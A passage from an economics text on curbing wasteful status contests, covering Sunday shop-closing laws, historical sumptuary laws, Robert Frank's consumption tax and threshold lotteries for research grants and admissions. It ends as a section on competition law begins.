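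China went much further in July 2021, when it banned companies from making a profit by teaching core school subjects to pupils in the nine years of compulsory schooling. It also banned such lessons at weekends and in holidays. By February 2022 the number of tutoring centres had fallen from 124,000 to fewer than 10,000, according to the education ministry.

In September 2021 the ministry also prohibited several ways that tutors were getting around the ban: lessons by live-in tutors, lessons sold as housekeeping, and private classes whose cost several families shared. Inspectors can find a company with a sign and a website much more easily than a tutor working in a family's home.

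Hidden lessons also tend to cost more than large classes. In the model from the first section, people put less effort into a substitute when it is more expensive, so the ban may well have reduced total tutoring. But richer families can still pay for hidden lessons, and the ban did not make places at the best schools less scarce. A limit like this can therefore reduce escalation while making the contest less fair.

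### When shops may open

Suppose two shops each earn 100 a week, and a shop that opens alone on Sunday takes 10 from its rival. Staffing the shop that day costs 5. Each shop gains 5 by opening alone, but if both open, neither wins trade from the other and each earns 95. A law that kept both closed on Sunday would make both shops better off, though it might not benefit their customers.

Germany's federal closing law was mainly meant to protect shop workers from long and unsocial hours (Schmerkotte, *Shop Closing Laws in Germany*, 2025). For decades most shops had to close at 6:30 pm on weekdays. Parliament gradually loosened the rule, but in 2004 the Constitutional Court upheld the remaining ban on opening after 8 pm and on Sundays. The case began after the department store chain Kaufhof opened on a Sunday by labelling its goods as souvenirs (DW, *High Court Rejects Liberalizing Store Hours*,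 2004).

The German states have set shop hours since 2006, and most soon lifted the limits on weekdays. Hesse lets shops open around the clock from Monday to Saturday, while Bavaria still closes them at 8 pm. Sunday rules have changed much less because the constitution protects Sunday as a day of rest from work and of "spiritual elevation". The courts require a weighty reason for any exception, and they do not count a shopkeeper's wish for sales or a customer's wish to shop as one.

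Since 1994, shops in England and Wales larger than 280 square metres have been allowed to open for only six hours on a Sunday, while smaller shops can open for as long as they like. The rule was partly meant to help independent shops, but supermarket chains have since opened thousands of convenience stores, many of them just under the size limit. In 2016 the House of Commons rejected a plan to let councils extend the hours of large shops.

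Studies of longer shop opening hours give mixed results on jobs. Mario Bossler and Michael Oberfichtner (2017) found that the German reforms raised employment in food shops by 3 to 4 percent, all of it part-time. Claudia Senftleben-König (2014) found a moderate loss of jobs in retailing as a whole, partly at small shops. Both findings could be true if supermarkets hired people while small non-food shops lost trade.

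Longer opening hours have not clearly lowered prices either. Christos Genakos and Svetoslav Danchev (2015) compared 30 European countries and found that employment rose after countries deregulated Sunday trading, but found no clear change in prices. In Quebec, Georges Tanguay and colleagues (1995) found that large stores raised their prices after the province relaxed its rules, probably because longer hours made them more attractive. Any benefit to customers seems to come mainly from convenience.

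### Hesse's shops without staff

In 2020 the supermarket chain Tegut began opening small automated shops, called teo, where customers let themselves in and pay at a machine. According to *A German law protecting Sundays is forcing a supermarket chain to close* (Prakash, 2024), Sundays brought in up to 30 percent of the shops' weekly sales. On 22 December 2023 Hesse's highest administrative court ruled that teo branches were shops like any others and had to close on Sundays.

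Tegut's Thomas Stäb called the ruling "entirely grotesque" and compared the shops to walk-in vending machines. The court had reasoned that the law protects more than shop workers. According to the services union ver.di's summary of the ruling in a statement to Hesse's parliament (Hessischer Landtag, *Ausschussvorlage ASA 21/2*, 2024), Sunday must also interrupt weekday business for everyone else, and shopping is part of that business whether or not anyone serves the customers.

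Stäb then lobbied the state's politicians in person, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Automated Mini-Markets Could Upend Germany's Store Closure Laws* (2024). In July 2024 the parliament exempted fully automated shops of up to 120 square metres that sell only food, household supplies and toiletries (*Drittes Gesetz zur Änderung des Hessischen Ladenöffnungsgesetzes*, Gesetz- und Verordnungsblatt für das Land Hessen, 2024). This allowed all 25 teo shops in Hesse to open on Sundays again.

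The bill's sponsors argued that a shop without staff does not interfere with rest from work on Sundays, and that a small shop attracts too few customers to disturb the day. Their explanation, in the Hessischer Landtag's *Drittes Gesetz zur Änderung des Hessischen Ladenöffnungsgesetzes*, rules out any scheduled work in these shops on a Sunday, including restocking. The shop-hours law expires at the end of 2030, which gives the state time to evaluate the exemption.

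Opponents doubted that the shops could run without staff. The Protestant churches pointed out that someone must be on call to fix a scanner or mop up spilled milk, work that arises only because the shop is open. Ver.di added that theft was already bringing in detectives. The Catholic bishops would have accepted automated shops in villages without a supermarket, but wanted to ban repairs and security staff on Sundays. They also wanted to stop supermarkets from partitioning off a small automated section, a loophole much like the one English chains found in the 280-square-metre rule.

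Other states have followed Hesse. Bavaria exempted automated shops of up to 150 square metres in July 2025, though towns may limit their Sunday opening to as few as eight hours. Baden-Württemberg adopted the same size limit in February 2026, but excluded four holidays. The Allianz für den freien Sonntag Baden-Württemberg (2026), a group of churches and unions, objected. According to Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag's *Drucksache 20/3750*, two higher courts also decided in 2025 that vending machines fall outside the shop-hours laws, whatever their size and number. A trader who sells the same goods from a row of vending machines can therefore get a different ruling from the Hessian court's.

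After residents complained about noise and litter, Regensburg used Bavaria's option and let automated shops open only from 8 am to 4 pm on Sundays. On two Sundays, city staff found the machines in one 23-square-metre shop selling outside those hours, and the city threatened the operator with a €1,000 penalty. It argued that the operator was gaining an unfair advantage over operators who complied, and that others would copy it if the city did nothing. In July 2026 a court refused to suspend the city's order (VG Regensburg, *Zum Begriff des normativen Ermessens*, 2026).

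The teo shops' future was still uncertain after they were allowed to open on Sundays. The supermarket group Edeka took over much of Tegut's business, including the teo shops, and passed 35 of the shops to a start-up, Yobsti, from 1 November 2026. Schader (2026) reports in *Tschüss, Teo* that Yobsti had previously run four village shops with eight people and planned to change the teo shops' opening hours and product range.

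### Whom the closing laws protect

Critics argue that the laws mainly protect businesses already allowed to open. The economist Jan Büchel told Prakash that more alternatives to kiosks and petrol stations on Sundays could lower prices. Retailers complain that they must close while online shops take orders all week, which shifts sales to a channel the laws do not cover. The retailers' association Handelsverband Hessen, in *Reform der Sonntagsöffnung* (2026), wants more freedom to open on some Sundays, with staff working only if they volunteer. The president of Germany's chambers of commerce wants to change the constitution so that shops can open every Sunday, according to n-tv's *DIHK-Präsident will Grundgesetz für mehr Sonntagsöffnungen ändern* (2026).

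Voluntary Sunday work has the same weakness as the British opt-out, because a manager may notice who volunteers. Defenders of the closing laws also deny that these laws protect stronger businesses. A submission to the Bayerischer Landtag, Bavaria's parliament, predicts that big chains will use automated shops to drive out the remaining local shops with staff. The chains can afford the equipment more easily, but REWE, a large supermarket group, told the Hessian parliament that it was testing such shops in places that no competitor served.

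The defenders' better argument is that a day off is worth more when friends and family have it too, so a free Tuesday does not make up for a lost Sunday. A worker cannot arrange a shared day off alone. Formula One's compulsory factory shutdowns rest on similar reasoning, since engineers can take a holiday without falling behind only if rival teams stop too.

Automation weakens the argument that closing rules prevent wasted effort. If a machine cuts the cost of opening on a Sunday in the two-shop example from 5 to 1, two open shops waste only 2 between them instead of 10. But each shop now gains 9 by opening while its rival is closed, up from 5, so a closing rule saves less and needs stricter enforcement. The case for a shared day of rest then depends on how much an open shop disturbs people who don't work in it. A 40-square-metre shop in a village may disturb them very little, but residents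 of Regensburg evidently found an open shop harder to ignore.

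## Sumptuary laws and taxes on luxury spending

For centuries, governments in Europe and Asia used sumptuary laws to limit what people of each rank could wear or serve at table. Dress was a positional contest then, as it is for Frank's job candidates.

### What each rank could wear

In 1363 the House of Commons complained to Edward III that labourers were dressing like craftsmen and squires like knights, and that this was driving up prices. Parliament responded by capping the price of the cloth each rank could wear, as Baldwin (1923) recounts in *Sumptuary Legislation and Personal Regulation in England*.

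| Rank | Highest price for a whole cloth |
|---|---|
| Servants | 26s 8d |
| Craftsmen and yeomen | 40s |
| Gentlemen with under £100 a year from land; merchants with goods worth £500 | 60s |
| Gentlemen with at least £133 a year from land; merchants with goods worth £1,000 | 66s 8d |
| Lesser knights | 80s |

Ploughmen and shepherds could wear only coarse wool at a shilling a yard, and servants could eat meat or fish only once a day. Offenders forfeited the clothes. Baldwin found almost no sign that anyone enforced the law, and Parliament repealed it the next year.

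Later English laws had harsher penalties. An act of 1533 fined offenders 3s 4d for each day they wore forbidden clothes, according to Hooper's *The Tudor Sumptuary Laws* (1915). An act of 1554 set a penalty of three months in prison and £10 a day for wearing silk trimmings on hats, belts or shoes. The act applied to most people with less than £20 a year, so one day's offence could cost them at least half a year's income.

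Florence passed its first sumptuary law in 1281, and its rules focused mainly on women. The version published in 1356 banned enamelled buttons decorated with pearls or precious stones, even at home. Creus (2026) reports that servants who broke the rules and could not pay the fine faced a public flogging.

The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868, also regulated dress by rank. Donald Shively describes their rules in *Sumptuary Regulation and Status in Early Tokugawa Japan* (1964). An order of 1628 restricted ordinary farmers to cotton and hemp but let village headmen wear rough silk. In 1683 the government banned embroidery and all-over tie-dyeing on women's clothes. It enforced the rules less through fixed fines than through occasional severe punishments. In 1681 the shogun Tsunayoshi noticed how richly the wife of the Edo merchant Ishikawa Rokubei was dressed. He confiscated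 the family's property and banished them from the city.

### Beads, linings and licences

A law that lists forbidden goods encourages people to wear something not on the list. In a story by the Florentine satirist Franco Sacchetti, an official tells a woman that she is wearing too many buttons. She replies that they are beads, because they have no buttonholes. Another woman says that her fur is not ermine but "lattizzi", which the law did not mention.

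English officials had similar trouble with real clothes. In 1562 Elizabeth I's government limited the cloth in a pair of hose (padded breeches) to one and three-quarter yards. It made tailors and hosiers post bonds of £40 and ordered a search of every hosier's house once every eight days. When the city's legal officer told London's hosiers they could not add an extra lining, their customers went to hosiers outside Temple Bar, at the city's edge, who would sew it in. Then starch made much larger ruffs possible, and the government had to issue a new rule about them in 1580. The older laws were already hard to follow. In *Noting Certain Statutes to be Enforced*, a notice of 1562, the Privy Council admitted that the 1533 act had too many clauses to summarise.

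In Japan, rich townsmen wore plain coats with expensive silk linings, and dyers developed elaborate painted patterns that were not listed in the 1683 order. People jokingly called such orders "three-day laws" because they were so quickly ignored.

Some cities sold permission to wear restricted clothing and jewelry. In 1373 Florence let women wear gold, silver, pearls or silk brocade if they paid 50 florins a year. The text of the law, in Sources for Western Society's *A Sumptuary Law*, states that the officials were looking for revenue. The fee was more than a skilled worker's yearly earnings, which *The Political Economy of Status Competition* (Desierto and Koyama 2024) puts at about 37 florins. It kept poorer women out of the contest but didn't restrain rich ones, because it was a flat fee and a woman who had paid it could add another string of pearls at no extra charge. Siena charged far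 less. For three small coins, an owner could register a dress, have officials attach a lead seal to the hem and wear it for three years (Hohti Erichsen, *The Art of Artisan Fashions*).

Enforcers were often reluctant, especially when the offender was powerful. In 1427 Florence could not find citizens willing to serve on its enforcement board. In 1580 the Lord Mayor of London rebuked a senior judge's son-in-law for his oversized ruffs. The judge then refused to enter the mayor's house, and the mayor begged the Lord Treasurer to intercede, according to a letter in British History Online's *Costume*. Servants were easier to punish. In 1565 the city detained a servant named Richard Walweyn until he bought lawful hose, and displayed his old pair as an example of folly. Gentlemen caught in similar hose only had to promise, on a bond of £20, to dress properly.

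Officers also struggled to tell whether a man in silk was rich enough to wear it. A proclamation of 1577 dealt with this by using tax records. A man who claimed to be richer than the records showed could try to prove it, but he then risked paying tax on the higher figure.

Parliament repealed all the English dress laws in 1604. Baldwin suggests that legislators had perhaps learned how hard the laws were to enforce. Hooper gives a more specific reason: the Commons had just rejected, by 50 votes, a bill that would have let James I regulate dress by proclamation, and the government got the repeal through only after dropping that power. Many members still believed that the state should regulate dress.

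The laws did have some effect where neighbours knew each other's rank. In Wildberg, a German community of about 1,300 people, officials fined 110 people, or about one in twelve, in the year from February 1713, mostly over small items or calico.

### Limits that guarded rank

Desierto and Koyama collected 1,181 sumptuary laws from across Europe to find out when governments passed them. In their model, the elite cares about the gap between its own display and that of the people below it. Very poor commoners pose no threat. As commoners grow richer, they begin to buy fine clothes but cannot yet afford to defy a ban, so a law is worthwhile for the elite. Once they are rich enough to pay for evasion, the elite does better by spending more on its own clothes.

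The model therefore predicts that such laws become more common as incomes rise and then die out, and the European data roughly follow this pattern. The link is weaker when each country is compared only with itself over time, and early income figures are unreliable.

Evidence from Italian cities is stronger. After the Black Death, plague returned to cities at largely random times, killing workers and raising the survivors' wages. A city with one more outbreak in the previous two decades passed about 1.2 times as many sumptuary laws. The effect was small or absent in cities ruled by a despot. The model's explanation is that despots took so much of the income that commoners were less of a threat. However, the data cover only the number of laws, not their contents, and the Italian series ends in 1500, before the decline.

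These findings suggest that many sumptuary laws were limits one side imposed on the other, rather than agreements among rivals to save money. Suppose that in the first section's contest, with its prize of 100, one rival can cap only the other's spending at 10. The outcome is the same as when one rival cheats on a shared cap: the rule-maker expects to gain 46.8 and the other 21.6, compared with 25 each without a cap. Total spending still drops from 50 to 31.6, but the whole benefit goes to the rule-maker. The rule-maker would gain only 40 if the cap applied to both, so a ruling group has good reason to exempt itself.

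Some laws did aim at waste. Genoa applied the same limits to nobles and commoners, and a law of 1449 described money tied up in clothes and jewels as "dead" when it could be earning profits in trade. An English proclamation of 1574, *Enforcing Statutes of Apparel*, cited the harm to young gentlemen who were ruining themselves to look important, and the loss of money sent abroad to pay for foreign silk.

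### Frank's tax on spending

In *Luxury Fever* (1999), Robert Frank proposes reducing wasteful display by replacing the income tax with a steeply progressive tax on a household's total spending. The tax office would calculate that spending as income minus savings, so it would need no list of forbidden goods.

Suppose the tax is zero on the first $30,000 of purchases, 20 percent on the next $50,000, 50 percent from there up to $500,000 and 100 percent above that. A household that earns $180,000 and saves $30,000 has $150,000 left. It can buy $120,000 worth of goods and pay the $30,000 tax on them, which is $10,000 on the spending taxed at 20 percent and $20,000 on the $40,000 taxed at 50 percent. If it wants a car that costs $20,000 more, it must also pay $10,000 in tax, so it must take $30,000 out of its savings. A household in the top band that adds a $2 million wing to its mansion pays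 $4 million, including tax.

Frank expects rich families to respond by building smaller wings. Since their neighbours would do the same, each mansion would look as impressive as before. He also expects the effect to spread down the income scale, because people copy those just above them. Frank notes that the median new American house grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, although the median earner's income rose by only about 15 percent. Cheaper mortgages probably explain part of that growth.

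The tax office would need to know a household's income and the change in its savings, but not what it bought. It would have to count borrowing as negative saving, or a household could borrow money, put it in the bank and claim the deposit as a deduction. Houses are harder to deal with, because if buying one counted as saving, the tax would miss the purchase that worries Frank most. Employers could also provide cars and travel that never appear in a household's accounts.

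### When a tax is safer than a cap

In the two-rival contest, a tax of 100 percent doubles the price of effort, so each rival cuts its effort from 25 to 12.5. Each still pays 25, because 12.5 goes to the treasury, and still expects to gain 25. A cap of 12.5 produces the same effort, but each rival keeps the 12.5 it would have paid in tax and expects to gain 37.5. The tax leaves the rivals no better off unless the treasury returns the money, for example in equal shares, so its effect on them depends on who receives the proceeds, as with baseball's luxury tax.

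The cap and the tax also have different effects when the rivals are unequal. A cap low enough to limit both rivals gives them equal chances of winning, so it suits a contest that is meant to be even. The tax halves both rivals' effort but leaves their chances unchanged, so it suits a contest in which the prize should go to whoever values it most.

A government that wants to limit a good rarely knows how much people value it. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) gives a rule for choosing between a tax and a cap in that case. A tax fixes the price of an extra unit but leaves the amount uncertain, while a cap fixes the amount. The tax is safer if the harm from each extra unit rises more slowly than the unit's value to its buyer falls, and the cap is safer if the harm rises faster.

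For example, suppose the government does not know whether the first unit of some luxury is worth 80 or 120 to its buyers, and each further unit is worth 1 less than the one before. The table compares the best amount with the amount a tax or a cap would produce if set for the average case.

| Harm from an extra unit | Best amount (low value, high value) | With a tax | With a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
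| Always 40 | 40, 80 | 40, 80 | 60, 60 |
| Starts at 0 and rises by 3 per unit | 20, 30 | 5, 45 | 25, 25 |

With constant harm, a tax of 40 produces exactly the right amount in both cases, while the cap is off by 20. With steeply rising harm, a tax of 75 is off by 15 and the cap by 5.

Spending on clothes and cars probably belongs in the first row, because another thousand dollars of display does about the same harm whether total spending is slightly higher or lower. The dose of a dangerous drug belongs in the second row, which supports cycling's choice to set a fixed limit on blood thickness rather than charge riders for thicker blood.

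### The yacht tax and what people compare

The United States passed a narrower luxury tax in 1990. From January 1991, buyers paid 10 percent of the price above a threshold, which was $100,000 for boats, $30,000 for cars, $250,000 for aircraft and $10,000 for jewellery and furs. The tax on a $300,000 yacht was $20,000.

Yacht sales fell sharply. A study for Congress's Joint Economic Committee estimated that the tax had eliminated 7,600 jobs in boatbuilding. But sales had started falling before the tax began, and the country was in recession, so the tax was not the only cause. Buyers could also avoid the tax by choosing a used yacht or an untaxed luxury. In 1993 Congress repealed the tax on everything except cars, for which it lasted until 2002.

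Frank's tax would be harder to avoid in this way, because it covers used yachts and everything else a household buys. Boatbuilders would still lose their jobs if the tax worked, because it is meant to make people buy fewer yachts. Frank would phase it in, which would give workers time to move to other jobs.

Some survey evidence suggests that rank matters more for some goods than for others. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998) asked 257 students and staff at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between two worlds. About half preferred earning $50,000 where others earned $25,000 to earning $100,000 where others earned $200,000. Far fewer preferred a shorter holiday that was longer than other people's. In Sweden, Fredrik Carlsson and colleagues (2007) found that rank mattered a great deal for income and cars but hardly at all for leisure and car safety. The choices were hypothetical,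 and people may not like to admit they care about rank.

If the surveys are right, a tax on all spending is too broad, because it also falls on safer cars and dental treatment. Exempting such goods would again require a list, and sellers would try to get their products onto it.

### Frank's critics

In *Assume the Positional* (2006), Andrew Kashdan and Daniel Klein attacked Frank's proposals, arguing that he relies too readily on rank to justify intervention and gives too little weight to liberty and to the ways governments misuse their powers. People can also escape a contest by choosing other company or another pursuit in which to excel. Frank replied in *Taking Libertarian Concerns Seriously*, where he addressed their charge that he lacked "libertarian sensibilities". His broader defence is that governments have to tax something, and that taxing harmful spending lets them tax useful activity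 less. Many libertarians would accept a limit that rivals agreed among themselves but regard an imposed tax as coercion, as La Vie des idées' *Challenging the Libertarian Mind* points out.

The history of sumptuary laws supports Kashdan and Klein's distrust of governments, since ruling groups often used the laws against the people just below them. Frank's tax would instead fall most heavily on the biggest spenders. But a legislature would still set the rates and exemptions, and rich households would lobby it.

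The economist David Friedman accepts that people compare themselves with others but denies that this justifies redistribution. Frank had described such comparisons as "extremely local" in *Robert Frank's Reply*. Friedman answers in *My Response to Robert Frank's Reply* that, if so, a suburban family does not lower the standing of a poor family in the inner city, and concern for rank gives no reason to tax the suburban family for the poor family's benefit. Frank can reply that local comparisons form a chain, so spending at the top eventually raises what people much further down feel they must spend. That is a reason to tax spending at the top, but it does not settle who should get the money.

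Robin Hanson goes further in *Frank Folds*, arguing that if the harm is local, firms, clubs and homeowners' associations can deal with it themselves, leaving little for the state to correct. This works when the people who run the group gain from ending the contest, unlike the law partners who relied on long hours to decide whom to promote.

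## Lotteries among everyone who passes a threshold

Research funders have reason to limit the contest for their grants, because they want the research and have little use for the applications. They cannot easily cap or tax the effort, since nobody can check how many hours a researcher spends on a proposal. Several have instead turned to threshold lotteries, which can remove the benefit of improving a proposal that is already good enough to pass.

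### Good enough to enter the draw

Suppose 100 equally able researchers apply for 20 grants, each worth 100 hours of work to whoever gets it. An application that meets the funder's standard takes 5 hours to write, and the funder picks the winners at random from everyone who meets that standard. All 100 qualify, so each has a one-in-five chance of winning and gains 20 hours on average, or 15 after subtracting the 5 spent writing.

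A sixth hour of writing would not improve anyone's chances. The best plan is therefore to satisfice, the economist Herbert Simon's word for choosing an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Simon thought people satisfice because finding the best option is too difficult, but entrants in a threshold lottery have reason to satisfice even when they could easily do better.

If the funder ranks the applications instead, a researcher who spends 6 hours while everyone else spends 5 is sure of a grant. The others then have to spend more too. If the panel always picks the strongest applications, this is an all-pay auction, and equally matched researchers spend an average of 20 hours each. Their total is 2,000 hours, which equals the full value of the grants, compared with 500 hours in the lottery.

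The lottery saves effort only if the standard for entering it is fixed. Suppose the funder instead admits only the best 40 applications to the draw. Each place gives an even chance of a grant and is worth 50 hours of work, so the researchers compete for 40 prizes worth 50 hours each rather than 20 worth 100 hours each. The total at stake is still 2,000 hours, and equally matched rivals will together work that many hours to get into the draw.

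New applicants can also use up the saving. With 400 applicants, each expects a gain worth 5 hours and spends 5 hours applying, so the total returns to 2,000 hours. Shorter forms would not prevent this if enough people are interested, because a one-hour application could attract 2,000 applicants.

### Science lost to writing proposals

Academics at leading American universities spend about 19 percent of their research time preparing grant proposals, according to a survey cited in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019). In the paper's model, each researcher has an idea whose value the funder cannot see. A good idea is easier to write up well, so a strong proposal is evidence of a good idea. Researchers weigh the chance of a grant against the science they could do in the time spent writing the proposal. Writing sharpens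 their ideas, which makes up for a third of that time, and the rest is wasted.

The table uses the model's main example, in which ideas range in value from 0.25 to 1, and covers the simplest case, a panel that never makes mistakes.

| How the funder chooses | Average value of a funded project | Science lost to writing, per funded project | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funds the top 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
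| Funds the top 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Draws 15% by lot from the top 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

When the money covers only 15 percent of researchers, ranking loses 78 percent of the value of the science it funds. A lottery among the top 45 percent funds less valuable projects on average, but its net gain is almost 60 percent higher. The lottery saves effort here, even though it admits a fixed share of researchers, because the researchers are unequal. Those with good ideas can outdo the people just below the top 45 percent with little effort, while the people just below the top 15 percent are much closer rivals.

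A grant can also bring promotion or prestige, which benefits the winner but not science. If that benefit is worth another 0.25, the loss in the second row rises to 0.85, more than the funded research is worth. The funder would then do better to hand out the money at random.

Gross and Bergstrom chose these values to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from data. Real panels also make mistakes, which reduces the waste when grants are scarce, because polishing a strong proposal does less to improve its chances. But some evidence supports the model's prediction that effort depends on the prize and not on the application form. After Australia's medical research council halved the length of its main application in 2014, researchers spent more time on it.

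### Can reviewers tell the best from the good?

A lottery sacrifices little quality if reviewers cannot pick out the best projects. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, argued that reviewers cannot do so at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. An earlier analysis of more than 130,000 NIH grants had found that projects with better scores produced more. When Fang and Casadevall looked only at projects scored in the top 20 percent, the scores predicted output barely better than chance. They proposed that NIH reviewers identify the worthwhile applications and that a lottery choose among them.

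Reviewers also disagree with each other. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) describes a Finnish study in which two panels assessed the same proposals. Their agreement was 0.23 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and discussing the proposals did not improve it.

A threshold lottery still relies on reviewers to recognise bad projects. The NIH evidence covers only funded projects, so it cannot show how well reviewers do this.

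### Trials in four countries

The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery since 2013 for its Explorer grants, which give NZ$150,000 to unconventional ideas. Three reviewers each vote yes or no on an anonymous six-page application, and two yes votes put it in the draw. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, surveyed 126 applicants. Of these, 75 percent said the lottery made no difference to the time they spent on their applications, and only 16 percent said they spent less.

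From 2013 to 2019, the scheme's reviewers rejected 308 of 394 applications, and 56 of the 86 that passed received a grant. In 2016 and 2018, the council had enough money to fund every application that passed. Applicants were therefore competing mainly to persuade the reviewers, and the lottery did not change that. The council still awards the grants, and the University of Auckland's *HRC grants $1m plus to health researchers with innovative ideas* (2026) lists seven new ones.

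Knoke's *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* describes how the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany combined a jury with a lottery from 2017. In each round, the jury chose the best 15 to 20 proposals and the foundation drew the same number from all the eligible ones. Women's share of the grants rose from one in six to one in four. Sixty percent of projects led to publications, both among those the jury chose and among those drawn by lot. This is reassuring, but publication is a crude measure of quality. A mixed scheme saves less effort than a lottery for all the grants. If the funder in the 100-researcher example gives ten grants to the best applications and draws the other ten from the remaining 90, average effort falls only from 20 hours to about 14.

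The Swiss National Science Foundation uses lots only to break ties. A statistical model ranks the proposals and estimates how uncertain each rank is, and officials may draw lots among proposals they cannot separate at the funding line. At one point the foundation had decided only 4.5 percent of project applications this way (Horizons' *An almost fair system under stress*). Applicants still gain by writing a proposal strong enough to avoid the tie, so the draw can reduce bias but does little to reduce the effort they put in. The foundation's success rate for projects fell from 36 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025, and it has since limited the number of proposals per person (SNSF's *An investment for the economy and society* (2026)).

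The British Academy's scheme is closer to the worked example. Since 2022, reviewers for its small research grants, worth up to £10,000, have judged only whether an application is good enough. About 60 percent pass, and a lottery chooses among them. Applicant numbers have risen by about 70 percent, according to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, used the academy's fellowship schemes as a comparison and found about 500 additional applicants a year. In the 2025–26 round, the academy made 244 awards from more than 1,200 applications, a success rate of 19 percent.

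With 70 percent more applicants, total writing time falls only if each applicant spends at least 41 percent less time than before. The academy hoped to save applicants time, but the results it published in 2025 do not measure whether it did.

The results do show a change in who applies. Researchers of Asian or British Asian background made up 13 percent of applicants and 11 percent of winners before the lottery, and 19 and 17 percent afterwards. The gap stayed at two percentage points, so their share of awards rose mainly because more of them applied. Among all non-white researchers, the success rate seems to have improved too. Their share of applications rose from 25 to 35 percent and their share of awards from 19 to 34 percent, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025).

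A German foundation for innovation in university teaching holds its lottery before anyone writes a full proposal. In 2024 it received 6,033 bids of up to 1,500 characters and drew 500. Those applicants sent in 461 full proposals, and reviewers chose 152. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* that the process cost €4.2 million in working time, 68 percent less than the €13.1 million they would expect if everyone interested had written a full proposal.

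Most of the saving comes from thousands of people not having to write a proposal, which took its main author an average of 39 hours. The estimate probably overstates the saving somewhat, because without the lottery each proposal would have had a much smaller chance of success and applicants might have spent less time on it. Even the short bids took an average of six hours, although their quality made no difference to the draw.

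### One ticket per person

Applicants can also improve their chances in a lottery by getting more tickets. The United States limits new H-1B visas, which let employers hire skilled foreign workers, to 85,000 a year for most employers. Employers register the workers they want to hire, and the government holds a lottery when there are too many registrations. Until 2024 each registration was a separate ticket, so a worker could get several tickets by finding several employers to register them.

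If one registration in five wins, a worker with one registration has a 20 percent chance and a worker with five has about a 67 percent chance. If every worker has five, each worker's chance returns to 20 percent, but employers have filed five times as many forms. Registrations reached a record of more than 780,000, according to Adams and Reese's *Analyzing the FY 2027 Lottery Data*. More than half were for people with multiple registrations.

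In 2024 the government began randomly selecting people instead of registrations, using passport numbers to identify them. Eligible registrations fell from about 759,000 to 470,000, while the number of people registered hardly changed, from about 446,000 to 442,000. The change therefore removed most of the duplicates without driving applicants away. The registration fee did not rise from $10 to $215 until a year later, so it does not explain the fall. The currency platform EBS used a similar remedy, taking one message from each firm in random order.

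For the 2026 draw, the government kept selection by person but gave each worker one to four entries depending on the wage level offered, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Weighted Odds* (2026) explains. The levels compare a job's pay with that of similar jobs in the same area. Employers can therefore improve a worker's chances by paying more, and the law firm reports that this has prompted some with critical needs to do so. The worker receives the higher wages, so they are not wasted like hours of proposal writing. But if every employer moved up to the top level, the odds would be equal again and every employer would be paying more.

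Wolfsdorf Rosenthal's *H-1B Cap Reached* (2026) reports early official data that suggest the new draw strongly favoured better-paid jobs. Registrations also fell by 38.5 percent that year. An immigration lawyer quoted in NewsTimes' *38.5% drop in H-1B registrations for FY 2027* (2026) attributes most of the fall to a new $100,000 fee for workers outside the United States, so the fall is weak evidence about the effect of weighting.

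### Luck and merit

A threshold lottery can reject an excellent application and fund an adequate one. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) objects that a funder should never choose a proposal over one that is clearly better. Applicants' views of the lottery depend partly on how they fared. In New Zealand, 78 percent of Explorer grant winners found the lottery acceptable, compared with 44 percent of applicants whom the reviewers had rejected.

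From the 1970s, a national lottery allocated places at Dutch medical schools, with better odds for applicants who had higher grades. Later, those with an average of at least 8 out of 10 got in automatically. Critics still thought it unfair to ignore motivation and aptitude, and parliament abolished the lottery for students entering from 2017 onward. Each school then had to select its own students.

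Selection created a new contest, in which families who could afford it paid for courses to prepare their children for the tests. One professor told a colleague about drilling a granddaughter for a week. More than forty pupils said they had deliberately repeated a school year to raise their grades, according to Erasmus Magazine's *House of Representatives supports return of lottery system*. The same article reports mixed evidence on whether selection chose better students. Researchers in Groningen found little difference in results between selected students and those admitted by lottery, while Maastricht University said its selected students did better.

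Dutch law has allowed lotteries again since 2023, and in 2025 Groningen became the first medical school to return to one. Anyone with the required diploma and school subjects has an equal chance there, so higher grades bring no advantage. Amsterdam and Nijmegen have also switched, and Utrecht fills 80 percent of its places by lot, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Indirect discrimination?*. The other four schools still fill all their places by selection.

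Marieke Schuurmans, the vice-dean for education at Groningen's medical centre, says the school had been getting candidates who played it safe and whose parents could pay for preparation. But she does not consider a pure lottery ideal, and would prefer to reserve some places for local applicants, who are more likely to stay and work in the region, and for groups that rarely get in.

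## When competition law allows rivals to limit a contest

A research funder can switch to a lottery on its own, but competitors who want to limit a contest among themselves must agree to do so, and competition law usually forbids rivals to agree to compete less. In the first section's two-rival contest, a cap of 10 raises each rival's expected gain from 25 to 40. Price-fixing also makes its members richer, so we can't tell from the rivals' gain whether an agreement ends a wasteful race or exploits other people. That depends on who used to benefit from the 30 that the rivals together no longer spend. Outsiders may lose little if it paid for efforts that cancelled out, but if it paid for wages or discounts, employees or customers lose it.

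### Outright bans and judgments on effects

The American Sherman Act of 1890 forbids every agreement "in restraint of trade". Courts do not apply it literally, because every contract restrains the people who sign it. They treat a few kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers, as illegal per se, regardless of any evidence of good effects. They judge most others by the rule of reason, examining the market to decide whether the agreement promotes or suppresses competition. European Union law similarly separates agreements that restrict competition "by object" from those that do so only by effect.

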